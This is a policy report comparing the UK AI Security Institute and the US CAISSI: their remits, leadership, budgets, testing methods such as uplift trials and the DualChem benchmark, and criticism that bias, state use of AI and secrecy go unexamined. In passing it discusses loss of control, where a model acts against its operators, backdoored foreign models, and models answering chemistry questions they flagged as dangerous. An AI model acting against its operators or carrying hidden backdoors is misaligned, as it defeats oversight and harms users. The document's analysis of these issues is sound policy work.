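# National-security priorities of the UK and US government AI institutes, and the risks they leave without a public test

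## The two institutes and what a government test of a model is

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) are government bodies that test artificial intelligence models. A model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. The institutes mostly test frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, which a handful of companies build. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI all work with the American centre, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Staff at both institutes often examine a model before its public release, with the company's consent. Both governments have told their institutes to concentrate on threats to national security, chiefly cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

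The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that also looks after weights and measures. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tasks the centre with leading "unclassified evaluations" and coordinating with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Both institutes therefore sit inside departments mainly concerned with science or commerce and draw on security expertise from elsewhere in government.

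### What counts as a test

A pre-deployment test examines a model's abilities or safeguards before the developer releases the model to the public. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that stop a model from answering, for example, a request for a nerve agent recipe. Testers who want to know what the model is able to do may therefore ask for a version with reduced safeguards, meaning the company has removed some or all of them. Testing before release matters because the company can still retrain the model, add filters or hold it back. It matters most for open-weight models, because their developers publish the underlying files for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies.

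In an external test, someone other than the developer tests the model. The tester may be a private firm, a university group or a government, and the model may already be on the market.

A public tester is a government body that itself runs tests on models. A regulator has legal powers over a harm and may never examine a model. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does both jobs for cars. It crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The Associated Press drew the comparison with cars in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI and CAISI only run tests.

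Each test covers one class of harm, called a risk domain, such as cyber attack, biological weapons, discrimination or manipulation. A result in one domain gives little information about the others. For example, a model that cannot break into a server may still rank job applicants lower because of their surnames. Knowing that a government has tested a model is therefore of little use without knowing which domain the test covered.

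In a cyber test, the tester sets up a computer network with known weaknesses, closed off from the internet, asks the model to break in, and records how far it gets and how often. AISI used cyber tests to compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a wider gap of six to ten months. The comparison is an external test, but AISI did not need access to the open models before release, because a government needs no permission to examine files that are already public. The comparison measures what the models can do under test conditions, not how often criminals use them.

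A biological test often measures uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than without it. In the simplest design, testers recruit people with no training in biology and give them all the same task, using a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. Half can use the model, and the other half have only an ordinary web search. If 10 in 100 succeed without the model and 25 in 100 with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison group is essential because a model can provide a lot of alarming information about biology and still produce no uplift if the same material is easy to find online.

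Trials with people are slow, and testers often put questions to the model directly instead. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example from chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with the American centre on DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered correctly about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, which Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, found the most surprising result. Sehwag presents the work as a study of the uplift a novice can get, but a score on written questions is only indirect evidence of that, because a novice who has the correct answer can still fail in the lab.

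### Names, dates and directors

Both institutes were founded in 2023 with "safety" in their names. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute that year, according to *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24. The US AI Safety Institute came out of President Biden's executive order on AI, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates it to November 2023.

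The UK dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the US did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start. But the work did change somewhat, because on the same day the government gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, meaning the use of AI for crimes such as fraud and making child sexual abuse images.

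The US government presented its own change as a break with the past. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and complained that censorship and regulation had for too long been justified as national security.

The third American name came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the wording of the order, which is titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". As far as the law permits, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites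 and reports. Earlier contracts, regulations and historical documents may stay as they are. The exact day CAISI became CAISSI is unclear, but the new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The tasks NIST now lists for CAISSI are essentially those the Commerce Department announced in June 2025, when the institute was called CAISI, except that "SI" has replaced "AI". Both names are still in use, and the news on the CAISSI page still includes a "CAISI Assessment".

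CAISI's leadership has changed more than its tasks. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over the centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported. The centre still had no permanent leader on 8 November. By then the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House, as part of a longer dispute over who should lead American testing.

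AISI's leadership has also changed, though less dramatically. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung, who played a leading part in setting up the institute, stepped down as its chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By 30 November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who briefed the Prime Minister on the risks of advanced AI in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. So AISI advises the Prime Minister as well as testing models,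 and its directors can raise a danger with him even if no company has submitted a model that shows it.

### Why a company can refuse

Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model. The American centre works through what NIST calls "voluntary agreements" with developers. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

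President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, but still does not require them to. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

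AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. On 30 November 2026, Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but he could not point to any obligation on companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models.

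Companies have a reason to agree to government tests, since the testers may find flaws that the companies' own staff missed. In the documents they publish alongside new models, OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities that AISI found. But each company decides whether to take part, and the agreements it signs affect what the testers can see.

Governments also have legal powers that the institutes do not hold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models. CAISI is part of that department, and its staff seem to have tested one of them days before it went offline. According to Transformer, CAISI still played only a peripheral part in the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders. The department contained both a public tester with evidence about the model and officials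 with the power to block it, but no law required those officials to act on the evidence.

### Money and staff

The UK institute, AISI, has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, but published estimates of the gap differ. In November 2026 the Associated Press put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. In July Transformer had put AISI's funding at almost six times the American centre's.

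The two ratios differ mainly because the outlets counted the American budget differently. Transformer counted about $15 million for the year, made up of the $10 million that Congress appropriates and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the government had spread over two years. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million. Its ratio of eight to one implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, and Transformer's six to one implies about $90 million. At the October 2026 exchange rate, that range is roughly £60 million to £67 million. These figures are worked back from journalists' ratios, and an official annual account could change them.

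The official British figures do not show AISI's annual budget. Shortly before its Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million, which is about sixteen times the annual American appropriation. The announcement gave no number of years, so the money can't simply be added to an annual budget. Downing Street's larger figure of £500 million also covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, so it doesn't show AISI's income either.

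In July, Transformer put AISI's staff at more than three times that of its American counterpart, and the Associated Press has since reported departures from the US centre. Some members of Congress want to enlarge the centre. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for it, but a House rule on spending ceilings limited a narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to $20 million. The narrower bill would also write the centre's responsibilities into law for the first time. As of July neither bill had passed, and a future administration could still reshape or close the centre without Congress having to repeal a law.

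With budgets of this size, the institutes have to choose what to test, and DualChem suggests why. The partnership behind it began in February 2025, and its first benchmark appeared in autumn 2026. Experts assembled the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale kept the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. The benchmark measures only one part of one risk domain. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any domain the government cared about, and that the government had chosen chemistry.

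AISI has several times the budget of its US counterpart, but companies still release new models faster than any institute could examine each one for every harm. Both governments have responded by putting security first. The dispute is over whether that is the right priority when a public body can test only a few things.

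## The case for concentrating on cyber, biological and chemical threats

A public body that can test only a few things needs a remit that specifies which ones. In both countries, officials set that remit without passing a law. The British remit is in a press release of 14 February 2025 and a letter that Peter Kyle wrote to a parliamentary committee ten days later. The American remit is in a Commerce Department statement of June 2025, the AI Action Plan that the White House published that July, and the centre's current web page. Both remits cover cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, but otherwise they differ a good deal.

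### The British remit

In the press release, the UK government told the institute to study serious AI risks "with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

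Kyle (2025) repeated these points in his letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He added that his department was dealing with bias and free speech through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies for discrimination. He also instructed the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", so its remit covers Chinese open-weight models as well as closed American ones.

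Kyle ended his letter with loss of control, meaning harm from a model that acts against its operators' instructions without a malicious user. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". The press release did not mention this danger, and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, had reported for Fortune that the institute no longer seemed to be working on it. Kyle put loss of control back into the remit, but as a risk of "tomorrow", and he didn't name a team or a test for it.

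The exclusion of bias also leaves room for some work on it, because "will not focus on" is weaker than "will not test". A director could run a small project on discrimination without breaking the instruction, but anyone who wanted to spend a lot of money on one would have to explain it to a minister who had told Parliament that the subject belonged elsewhere.

### The American remit

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI six tasks. The central one is to make agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

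Two more tasks concern foreign systems. CAISI is to compare American models with those of "adversary" countries and track the adoption of foreign ones. It is also to look for foreign influence and for backdoors, which are hidden functions that let an outsider control or subvert a system. Its remaining tasks are to help write voluntary standards, work with the defence and intelligence agencies, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". CAISI therefore tests American companies' models and also helps defend those companies against foreign rules.

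The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) added radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons to the list. It also gave a reason for testing American models that the Commerce Department had not used. Because the US leads in AI, its adversaries will probably soon have models with similar dangers. Under the plan, CAISI was to research how far Chinese models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, where appropriate, publish the results. It was also to help DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control systems, and models' resistance to inputs designed to make them fail.

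The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. NIST staff could still see from the instruction which topics the administration disliked.

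The plan's recommendations are not legally binding. NIST still gives the Commerce Department's three examples of demonstrable risks after the centre's latest change of name.

| Subject | UK remit | US remit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives | Not by name | Yes, in the Action Plan |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Yes, with a dedicated team | Not by name |
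| Foreign models | Yes, on the same terms as others | Yes, with separate tasks on adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Outside the focus | Not by name |
| Political content | Freedom of speech is outside the focus | Chinese models only |
| Loss of control | Yes, as a future risk | Research on control, but no specific test |
| Opposing foreign regulation | No | Yes |

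The British remit starts with people who would misuse a model, including ordinary criminals. The American remit gives more weight to rival states. It covers a model that secretly works against its user, but only if an adversary built it. Kyle, by contrast, thought a model from any source might cause harm unprompted. Both governments introduced their lists with "such as", so they can add other risks. American officials could test a model's skill at fraud, for example, if they decided that fraud threatened national security.

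### Severity

Kyle's main argument is that a small institute should study "the most serious risks". Ian Hogarth made the same case when he described a team that evaluates "serious risks to the public". In the US, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for an enlarged centre with a clear mandate for large-scale AI risks. Neither Kyle nor Hogarth spelled out the reasoning, but it is easy to infer. A successful biological attack could kill a great many people and could not be undone, whereas a biased hiring tool harms its victims one at a time and a court can order compensation.

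How serious a threat is also depends on how likely the harm is. Kyle wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months. The evidence for cyber attacks has grown stronger since then. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a significant jump in models' ability to carry out large cyber attacks on their own. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an impromptu meeting with bank chiefs, and weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that protects American critical infrastructure still had no access to it. A government caught unprepared like this has good reason to test cyber capabilities early. But evidence that models have become more capable does not show how many attacks have occurred or how likely a biological attack is.

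The severity of these threats justifies testing for them first, but not testing for nothing else. If an institute can run twenty tests a year, the first cyber test of a new model may reveal an unknown danger, while the fifteenth will probably refine an answer the institute already has. A first test of whether the model manipulates its users could then be more useful than another cyber test, even if manipulation is the lesser harm. To justify leaving out other domains altogether, Kyle would have to show that the last cyber test is still more useful than the first test in any of them, and he did not try to.

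Severity doesn't match the British list very well either. Fraud, like discrimination, does its damage through many separate cases. Kyle included fraud and left out bias, so he must have used another criterion as well. Most likely, he included fraud because it involves criminals, and the public expects a security body to deal with them. He wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he cited no survey.

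Ranking risks strictly by severity would put loss of control near the top, because people who take that risk seriously think it could be as bad as a biological attack. The US Commerce Department does not mention it, so severity is an argument for a different US list of priorities.

### Skills and secrets that only the state has

To test whether a model has brought someone closer to a chemical weapon, a tester has to know the correct procedure, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Kyle relied on this point when he said the institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, and draws on the National Cyber Security Centre. In the US, IFP expects CAISI to develop its weapons tests with the energy and homeland security departments.

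Companies also accept that they can't do this work alone. Microsoft regularly tests its own models, but it said that testing for national security and large-scale public safety "must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*.

The argument is strongest for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is weaker for cyber attacks, because private security companies also employ people skilled at breaking into networks. It also applies less well to the American centre than to the British one, because the Commerce Department gave CAISI the unclassified tests. CAISI has to get classified information through other agencies, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how it can do so. The agreements of May 2026 allow evaluators from across government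 to take part in tests, some of them in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce gathers their feedback.

Testing for discrimination requires none of this. A university researcher can send a released model two thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. The state has no special knowledge to add, so it seems reasonable to leave the work to others. But the institutes do have early access to models. Few outsiders get a model before release, and fewer still get one with reduced safeguards. If a problem is much easier to fix before release, this access is a reason for the institutes to run the discrimination test too, or at least to let someone else run it through them.

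Hogarth claimed that security had always been the institute's focus. He was right that it had worked on security from the beginning, but Meyer pointed out that under Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, the institute had also looked at how AI could manipulate public opinion and reinforce bias in transport and emergency services. It had invited grant applications on those subjects too. An experienced security team is a good reason to keep doing security tests, but not much of a reason to avoid hiring a second team for other risks.

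### Harms that a test can show

The American remit relies on the word "demonstrable", but neither the Commerce Department nor NIST defines it there. It could mean that a test can show the harm or that the harm has already happened. The first reading is more plausible, because biological weapons would be an odd choice under the second, when the point of testing for them is to find the danger before anyone is attacked. The first reading also fits the May 2026 statement by Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, that "independent, rigorous measurement science" is essential to understanding frontier AI.

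Cyber tests fit this standard well because the model either gets into the server or doesn't, so two testers who watch the same run will agree on the result.

Howard Lutnick had a political reason for wanting clear results. In the Commerce Department statement, he complained about censorship and then promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not go into detail, but a worry about censorship supports testing for a narrow list of threats. Whether a model's answer about immigration is biased depends partly on who is judging it, and a government that scores such answers puts pressure on companies to change them. Nobody can abuse a test of server break-ins in that way. This is probably the most principled argument for keeping speech out of a public tester's work.

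But the White House then asked CAISI to assess Chinese models for party talking points. To do that, an evaluator needs a set of questions, a rule for recognising the party's line, and a count of how often the model repeats it. Another evaluator could use the same procedure to look for other political slants in an American model. So the administration's own plan relies on testers being able to measure political content. The objection to measuring it in American models is that the government would be judging Americans' speech. That objection is serious, but it doesn't affect whether the harm can be demonstrated, and it doesn't apply to harms such as a hiring tool that marks down certain surnames.

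The remit also includes some things that are hard to measure. IFP calls designing tests for backdoors an open research problem, but the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of finding them. Biological and chemical tests often rely on written questions or harmless substitutes. Cyber attacks are easier to measure, which is a good reason to begin with them, but plenty of what the US government includes is harder to measure than some of what it leaves out.

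### Small budgets and other bodies

The simplest argument for concentrating is that money is limited. The centre's 2026 budget was about $15 million, and IFP estimates that a "limited" version of the centre would cost $26 million a year. That version could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyber attacks, backdoors and Chinese propaganda, but would have to neglect many of its other tasks. IFP estimates that an "equipped" centre, able to carry out everything in the Action Plan, would cost $84 million. For 2027 the White House asked Congress for $27 million, which is close to the cost of the limited version.

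With $15 million, the centre could not run a serious programme in every domain, so a short list of domains is sensible. But the extra $58 million in IFP's larger budget would pay for more frequent tests, closer work with the intelligence agencies, analysis of attacks on infrastructure, and a bigger role in international standards. IFP priced only the tasks that the administration had already set, which do not include a test for discrimination, so the centre could have more than five times as much money and still leave out the same harms.

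City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) treats CAISI's mission and its funding as separate questions. The magazine belongs to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, and the article's summary states that CAISI "has the right focus but needs more capacity to do its work". Because the article supports the same mission even with more money, its defence of that mission can't rest only on a lack of funds and needs another argument, such as the severity of the threats. The UK government put bias outside the focus of its own, much better funded institute, which suggests that a lack of money doesn't fully explain the British choice either.

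Money may also become less of a constraint within the existing domains. IFP expects most of the engineering work to come at the start, after which a finished set of tests can run for many years without major changes and staff can move to new priorities. That may be too hopeful, since IFP also notes that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full abilities, and then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning. Still, if IFP is even partly right, the budget argument supports a narrow remit only for the next few years.

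Kyle said other people were dealing with the other harms. This is an ordinary division of labour, as when a ministry has one team for weapons and another for discrimination. Meyer had asked who would now monitor bias, and the government had not yet answered on the day of the renaming. Kyle's letter ten days later at least gave a reply.

The American plan divides the work in a similar way, though it does not assign bias to any agency. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived by AGORA, includes a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effect on jobs. NIST and CAISI are also to publish guidelines that help other agencies test AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. A health or finance regulator could then run its own tests using methods CAISI helped write.

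Kyle's argument for a division of labour depends on whether any other public body examines models for these harms. His example, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, supports the development of remedies for bias, which is useful but is not the same as examining a frontier model before release.

### Companies and politicians

Companies can refuse to take part, so a public tester needs to keep their goodwill. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised CAISI as "the right institutional home" for bringing companies together voluntarily, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This goodwill had helped CAISI complete more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST reported that developers frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards or none.

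Companies also benefit from the tests. According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the institutes' findings to make their systems more secure. Companies would welcome a finding that a model discriminates against job applicants less, because it could be used in a lawsuit. Some might share less if the institutes began looking for such problems.

That remains a guess. Neither Cooper nor Microsoft made support conditional on a narrow list in these statements. Cooper spoke of "safety and national security risks", and Microsoft mentioned criminal misuse, which goes further than the Commerce Department's examples. Companies had also agreed to work with the American institute before Lutnick issued its current instructions, and CAISI later renegotiated those partnerships to match those instructions. A developer refusing a wider test, or withdrawing a model because of one, would be better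 evidence.

The last argument is that a narrow remit survives changes of government. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI but kept the institute that came out of it. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports the view of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the core mission continued under a new name because it had bipartisan support. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, by Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law and AI, says both parties should prioritise guarding against these risks. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, complains that no statute authorises CAISI. Conservative support for strengthening a body founded under Biden is good evidence that the subject appeals to both sides.

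A centre known for testing bias would plausibly not have survived in Washington in 2025, given what the White House told NIST to delete from its framework. An official who wanted to save the testing staff had good reason to accept the shorter list, but that reason has no bearing on how harmful discrimination or manipulation is. The focus has not protected the centre's influence either, as its minor part in the decision on Mythos and Fable showed. The argument is even weaker in Britain, where AISI was still working on bias and public opinion when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and the new government kept it for seven months before changing its name.

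## The case that a security remit leaves other harms unexamined

On the day the UK government replaced "safety" with "security" in its AI institute's name, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, worried about a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". According to its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), "safety" covers harm in general, including faults in an aircraft or a reactor, while "security" often implies an attacker.

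A hiring tool can mark down certain surnames, and a model can disobey its operators, without an attacker being involved. Kyle brought disobedient models back into the remit ten days later but left out discrimination, which is why much of the British criticism has been about it. American critics have worried more about secrecy and the military's own use of AI.

### Discrimination

Michael Birtwistle is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI and data affect people. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he objected that ministers had cut bias from AISI's scope, and said it was unclear whether they still had a plan for such harms "if not in AISI". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

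Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation up to the most extreme. That is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's reply that the focus had been on security from the start, unless Sunak was describing the ambition and Hogarth the work that staff actually did. A record of how staff spent their time before February 2025 would settle the question. If nobody at the institute ever tested a frontier model for discrimination before its release, Birtwistle lost only the promise of such testing.

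In October 2025 he told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, why he wanted an examiner at that stage, describing how bias spreads (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). A developer trains a large model, other companies build products on it, such as software that sorts CVs, and employers buy the products. If the model tends to favour some applicants, every product built on it can inherit the tendency. The employers can't audit the model and may lack the technical knowledge to try. A fault in a popular model could affect applicants to thousands of companies, whereas a fault in a company's own tool, such as the recruitment tool Amazon once withdrew, affects applicants only to that company.

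Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster who gave evidence at the same hearing, described the case of Jess Smith, a Paralympian born without one of her lower arms. She found that an AI tool could not enhance pictures of her without adding the missing arm. Fong blamed the training data, and said the company had very little to offer her when she complained. Because the fault came from the developer, an examination before release would have been a good opportunity to catch it.

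Birtwistle also told the committee that Britain has no regulator for AI in recruitment or in large parts of the public sector, such as benefits and tax administration. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, had said that its funding limits how far it can respond to AI.

The government's reply is that the law already covers these harms. Kyle had mentioned his department's work on AI assurance, which he said would make sure the whole economy adopts AI safely. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then the junior minister for AI, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights a fuller answer. He said that equality and data protection law apply to AI just as they apply to older statistical methods (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Regulators mostly check compliance after release, and AISI adds an assessment before release. He called this combination "an appropriate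 starting position".

For discrimination, half of the combination is missing, because Kyle had told AISI not to focus on bias. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system. He gave one example, the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decisions. Birtwistle had complained that the same Act makes it easier to take such decisions without people's consent. Narayan also admitted that he had not seen a single review of the gaps in AI regulation. His department had found one gap, chatbots that fall outside the Online Safety Act, and had asked Parliament for powers to close it.

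Existing law also works only for people who know that something has happened to them and can afford to complain. The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned a legal analysis from the AWO agency, which found that the routes for enforcing data and human rights would fail most people in most cases. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, was more confident, and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports. But Birtwistle's complaint is strongest in areas such as recruitment, which, unlike privacy, have no regulator of their own.

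The disagreement between Birtwistle and Narayan depends on where the bias in a finished product comes from. Researchers could find out by sending CVs that differ only in the surname to a large model and to several hiring products built on it, though the makers of those products would have to cooperate. If most of the products showed the same gap between surnames as the model, a test of the model before release would catch the bias, and AISI would be well placed to run it. If the gaps varied widely because each company's instructions and filters change the ranking, a regulator of employers would be a better judge and AISI's absence would matter less.

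Kyle had invoked public expectations, and Birtwistle cited polling on them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's research, 72% of people said that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, ten percentage points more than two years earlier. People also put fairness, safety and positive social effects ahead of economic benefits and the speed of innovation. These answers count against a government that neglects fairness for the sake of growth. They are little evidence of how people would choose between testing for bias and testing for biological weapons, because Birtwistle did not report that people were asked to make that choice.

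Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He said that if the government stops asking what data companies use, the largest internet platforms will make decisions about training data out of public view. Adding a bias test to AISI's list would not address this concern, since a tester can measure how a model behaves without seeing the data it was trained on.

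### The state's own use of AI

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. In her response to the renaming, she worried about armed forces and intelligence agencies using frontier models, and did not mention bias. AI companies had recently announced a series of national security projects. Khlaaf argued that the models bring serious risks to such work, because they have cybersecurity weaknesses and an adversary can extract sensitive data from a model trained on it.

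She partly welcomed AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory because the institute might now investigate these risks, but she feared it would do so badly. "Piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear a military system before it was ready, and an official who wanted to buy the system could then cite the test. She asked for independent evaluation to the standard of safety-critical engineering, "insulated from industry partnerships".

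Khlaaf asked explicitly for distance from the companies. Distance from the defence ministry also matters, because a tester who relies on the ministry for secrets and expertise may go easy on its systems. The UK government gave her some grounds for concern about industry. The press release announcing the new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic, and said the government wanted more agreements with leading AI companies to raise productivity and growth. A separate unit called Sovereign AI handled the partnership, so the deal did not place AISI's testers under an obligation to Anthropic. But the department that wanted Anthropic's help with growth also employed the testers who were supposed to find faults in the company's models.

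Kyle's letter bears on Khlaaf's worry, although he did not mention her. He wrote that AISI works with the defence laboratory to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI, meaning scientific abilities that could serve either civilian research or weapons. These tests measure what a hostile user could do with a model. Kyle did not give AISI the separate job of testing systems that the Ministry of Defence wants to buy, such as one that summarises intelligence reports. On his description, the partnership would not scrutinise military systems at all, so it would not provide the rigorous scrutiny Khlaaf wanted, or even the superficial scrutiny she feared. To show that the partnership does more than he described, someone would have to name a military system that AISI examined before the armed forces used it, and say whether a bad result delayed it. The ministry might well keep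 that information secret.

Civilian departments use AI on the public too. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes evidence of AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton told the committee about the Home Office's interest in using AI to assess people's ages. She said that trauma can change how a person ages, and that a system trained on faces from one region may misjudge people from another. The Home Office is also AISI's partner in the criminal misuse team, so if AISI tested the age software, it would be checking the work of a department it depends on.

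Narayan told the committee that each department is responsible for its own ethics and legal compliance, and that the Government Digital Service writes standards for them all. When Chi Onwurah asked what powers the service has to enforce those standards, he said this was outside his portfolio and offered to write to her. A department may review its own software well, but its review is not an external test.

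### Secrecy

The American critics start with who holds the results. In June 2026 President Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, the final say on which models cross a classified threshold of cyber capability. Merve Hickok, president of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classification has a purpose, because adversaries who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect. She objects that nobody outside can check the judgement. When the US government approves drugs, sets vehicle safety rules or issues environmental permits, courts and journalists can examine the decision afterwards through some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Hickok found no such arrangement here and no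 duty to give Congress an unclassified summary.

She also objects that the order treats data almost entirely as a matter of cybercrime and does not deal with the mass collection of personal information to train models or the profiling that models make possible. Meanwhile, the government gains early access to systems trained on that information.

These two objections need different remedies, because the government could publish every cyber result without ever testing a model's effect on privacy, or run excellent privacy tests and keep the results secret. Hickok wants a robust public standard for evaluating AI, which would address both objections if it covered privacy.

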